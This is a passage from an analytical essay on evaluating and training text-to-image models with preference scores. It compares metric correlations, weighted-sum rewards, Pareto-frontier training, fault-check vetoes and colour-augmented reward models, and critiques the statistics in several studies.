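If the categories are of equal size, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so some of the narrow wins could be luck. DA Score's lead on colour is too large to be luck. The average correlation over the eight categories is 0.53 for VQA Score, 0.51 for ImageReward and 0.34 for CLIP score. It is only 0.09 for the aesthetic score, which is expected when people are rating how well an image matches its prompt.

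The pictures came from older systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. Many of the question-answering metrics' scores for these pictures were already close to the maximum, so the metrics may be less useful for distinguishing good pictures from very good ones on newer models.

### The case for one number and the case for several

Some decisions need a single ranking. A developer who compares 20 settings on five scores has to release one of them, but one setting rarely leads on all five. If two samplers are equally good and the five scores vary independently, the chance that one sampler leads on all five is only 1 in 16. Otherwise the developer has to weigh the scores against each other, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible. HPSv3's close agreement with the human ranking of 11 finished models shows that one number can work well for comparing models that nobody has optimised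 against it. Using the number for tuning is riskier, but less risky than following its gradient.

Scoring several qualities separately shows which ones a change has made worse. HEIM, a 2023 benchmark from a team led by Stanford researchers, rates models on twelve aspects, including prompt match, aesthetics, originality and bias. MPS predicts an overall preference and separate ones for aesthetics, prompt match and detail. OneIG-Bench scores alignment and diversity separately, so its guidance sweep could show diversity falling after alignment had stopped improving. The dataset for *HPSv3++*, a 2026 project, has 95,000 pairs that people or automated checks labelled for prompt match and 117,000 labelled for aesthetic quality.

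Separate scores don't guarantee that each one measures only what it is meant to. In Mannering and colleagues' study, attractive faces ranked higher even when the question was only about quality. Researchers who report twelve scores can also emphasize the three that improved, unless they name the important ones in advance.

### Adding scores together

A weighted sum of scores is still one number, and an optimiser can exploit its errors, though this is harder if the errors of the individual scores cancel. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), found that HPSv2 and PickScore had opposite biases in brightness and colour, with PickScore giving higher scores to dim light and muted colours. Averaging the choices of several preference models gave the best results in that study. But its predecessor, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), suggested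 that HPSv2 may share some biases with many other models, and averaging does not remove shared biases.

Adding scores together also lets a gain on one quality offset a loss on another. Suppose three pictures score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for prompt match and appeal. With weights w and 1 − w, the better of the two lopsided pictures always gets at least 5 and the balanced picture gets 4, so no choice of weights selects the balanced picture, even if everyone would prefer it.

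*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests combined rewards in training. A model trained on GenEval alone drew the requested objects correctly but often simplified the composition and left out the background. Adding HPS as a second reward restored richer scenes. Liang and colleagues say the model still took shortcuts, though milder ones that appeared later, and they still recommend stopping training early. Penalising drift from the original model only delayed the faults, since runs with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. The evidence for these faults is a set of example pictures.

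Their scores show another weakness of sums. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP score, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights, using both their own method and GRPO:

| Training method | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.771 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

The CLIP score, HPSv2.1 and GenEval add up to 1.39 for GRPO and 1.51 for the new method. GRPO is slightly ahead on CLIP score and clearly ahead on HPSv2.1. GenEval determines which total is higher because its values vary over a much wider range, although the three scores have equal nominal weights.

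### Aiming at a Pareto frontier

One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier. All three pictures in the example above are on it, including the balanced one. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, by Ba and several of the same colleagues, uses such frontiers as training targets for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

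Before training, the method draws 50 pictures per prompt and keeps the score vectors on the frontier. During training, it moves the vectors of dominated pictures towards frontier vectors in the way that minimises the total squared distance. A picture with scores of (0.5, 0.7) would mostly move towards a frontier point at (0.6, 0.8), where the squared distance is 0.02, rather than one at (0.9, 0.5), where it is 0.20. GPT-4o checks the pictures for visible faults and removes scores whose optimisation causes them. Training then continues with the remaining scores and updates the frontier from new pictures.

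Ba and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail because they aim at one global maximum, C, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. But their formula for the earlier loss is C minus the weighted sum of scores, and since C is constant, it drops out of the gradient and can't misdirect training. The frontier more plausibly helps by giving training a reachable target for each prompt instead of pushing scores up without limit.

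The study's main measure is the share of pictures that beat the original model's on both ICT and HP, the two scores still used in training. It was 48.0 per cent for the new method and 36.2 per cent for training on HP alone. The 36.2 per cent figure conflicts with the rest of the table, where the model trained on HP alone beat the original on HP for 90.3 per cent of pictures and on ICT for 52.5 per cent. Unless the columns treat ties differently, at least 42.7 per cent must have improved on both, which would cut the new method's lead from about 12 points to at most 5.3. Only 17.1 per cent of the new method's pictures improved on all four of the study's scores, which were ICT, HP, CLIP score and HPS.

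The paper keeps ICT and HP because it classes them as strong predictors of human preference, with average accuracies of about 88 per cent. Those averages include the pairs that the researchers ranked themselves. On the human-labelled pairs alone, ICT and HP reach about 65 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for HPSv2, which the paper classes as weak.

Ten annotators compared the pictures. They preferred the new method to the original model 76 per cent of the time, to training on a weighted sum of all four scores 80 per cent of the time, and to training on HP alone 61 per cent of the time. These results support the method more than its automatic scores do. However, the study describes 300 prompts, while every published percentage is a multiple of 1/93. If each percentage comes from 93 answers, the standard error is about 5 points, and the lead over HP alone is only just distinguishable from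 chance. The comparison with the weighted sum also changes both the method and the set of scores, because the new method dropped two of the four.

### A veto instead of a sum

Ban and colleagues tried another way to stop one quality from paying for another. They examined 205 failures of a retrained FLUX.2-dev and found two recurring faults, garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic pictures where the prompt asked for another style. A vision-language model then checked for these faults during training. If z is a picture's preference reward relative to the average, and v is 1 when the checker finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

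z − v · max(z, 0)

A faulty picture with z = 1.5 gets 0, and one with z = −0.4 keeps −0.4. A clean picture gets no bonus, so the model can't earn reward just by passing the checker.

| Use of the fault checks | Win rate with Arena's preference model | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | 53% | 42% |
| Used as a veto | 63% | 57% |
| Left out | 64% | 58% |

The win rates are measured against the original model, again with Gemini as the judge. The veto did much better than the sum but no better than leaving out the checks. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto raised the win rates to 66 and 63 per cent. All these runs also rewarded the model for passing a checklist of what the prompt asked for. Training on a preference model alone gave win rates of only 51 per cent with Arena's model and 46 per cent with PickScore.

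Gemini had also chosen the best checkpoint of each run on the same 1,000 prompts, which probably inflates the win rates a little. In blind votes on Arena, a more independent check, the averaged model gained 69 Elo points over the original, equivalent to a win rate of about 60 per cent. Combining several rewards therefore produced pictures that people preferred.

### Training a score to ignore colour

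Ban and colleagues also tried to make their preference model less sensitive to colour. During training, they randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise. This should make colour a less reliable clue to which picture was preferred.

The earlier model of how a colour bias arises gives an idea of the effect. In that example, alignment and saturation had a correlation of 0.5, and the network gave saturation a weight of 0.2 although people chose purely by alignment. If random changes add variance j to the saturation, the weight becomes

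0.25 / (1.25 + 1.5 · j)

Setting j = 1 doubles the variance of saturation and reduces the weight to 0.09. Stronger changes reduce it further but never to zero, and they hide colour differences that people care about.

The main experiments measure how useful the preference model is in training, but not how its score responds to saturation. A direct test would be to score the recoloured photographs from *Guidance Matters* with versions of the model trained with and without the random changes.
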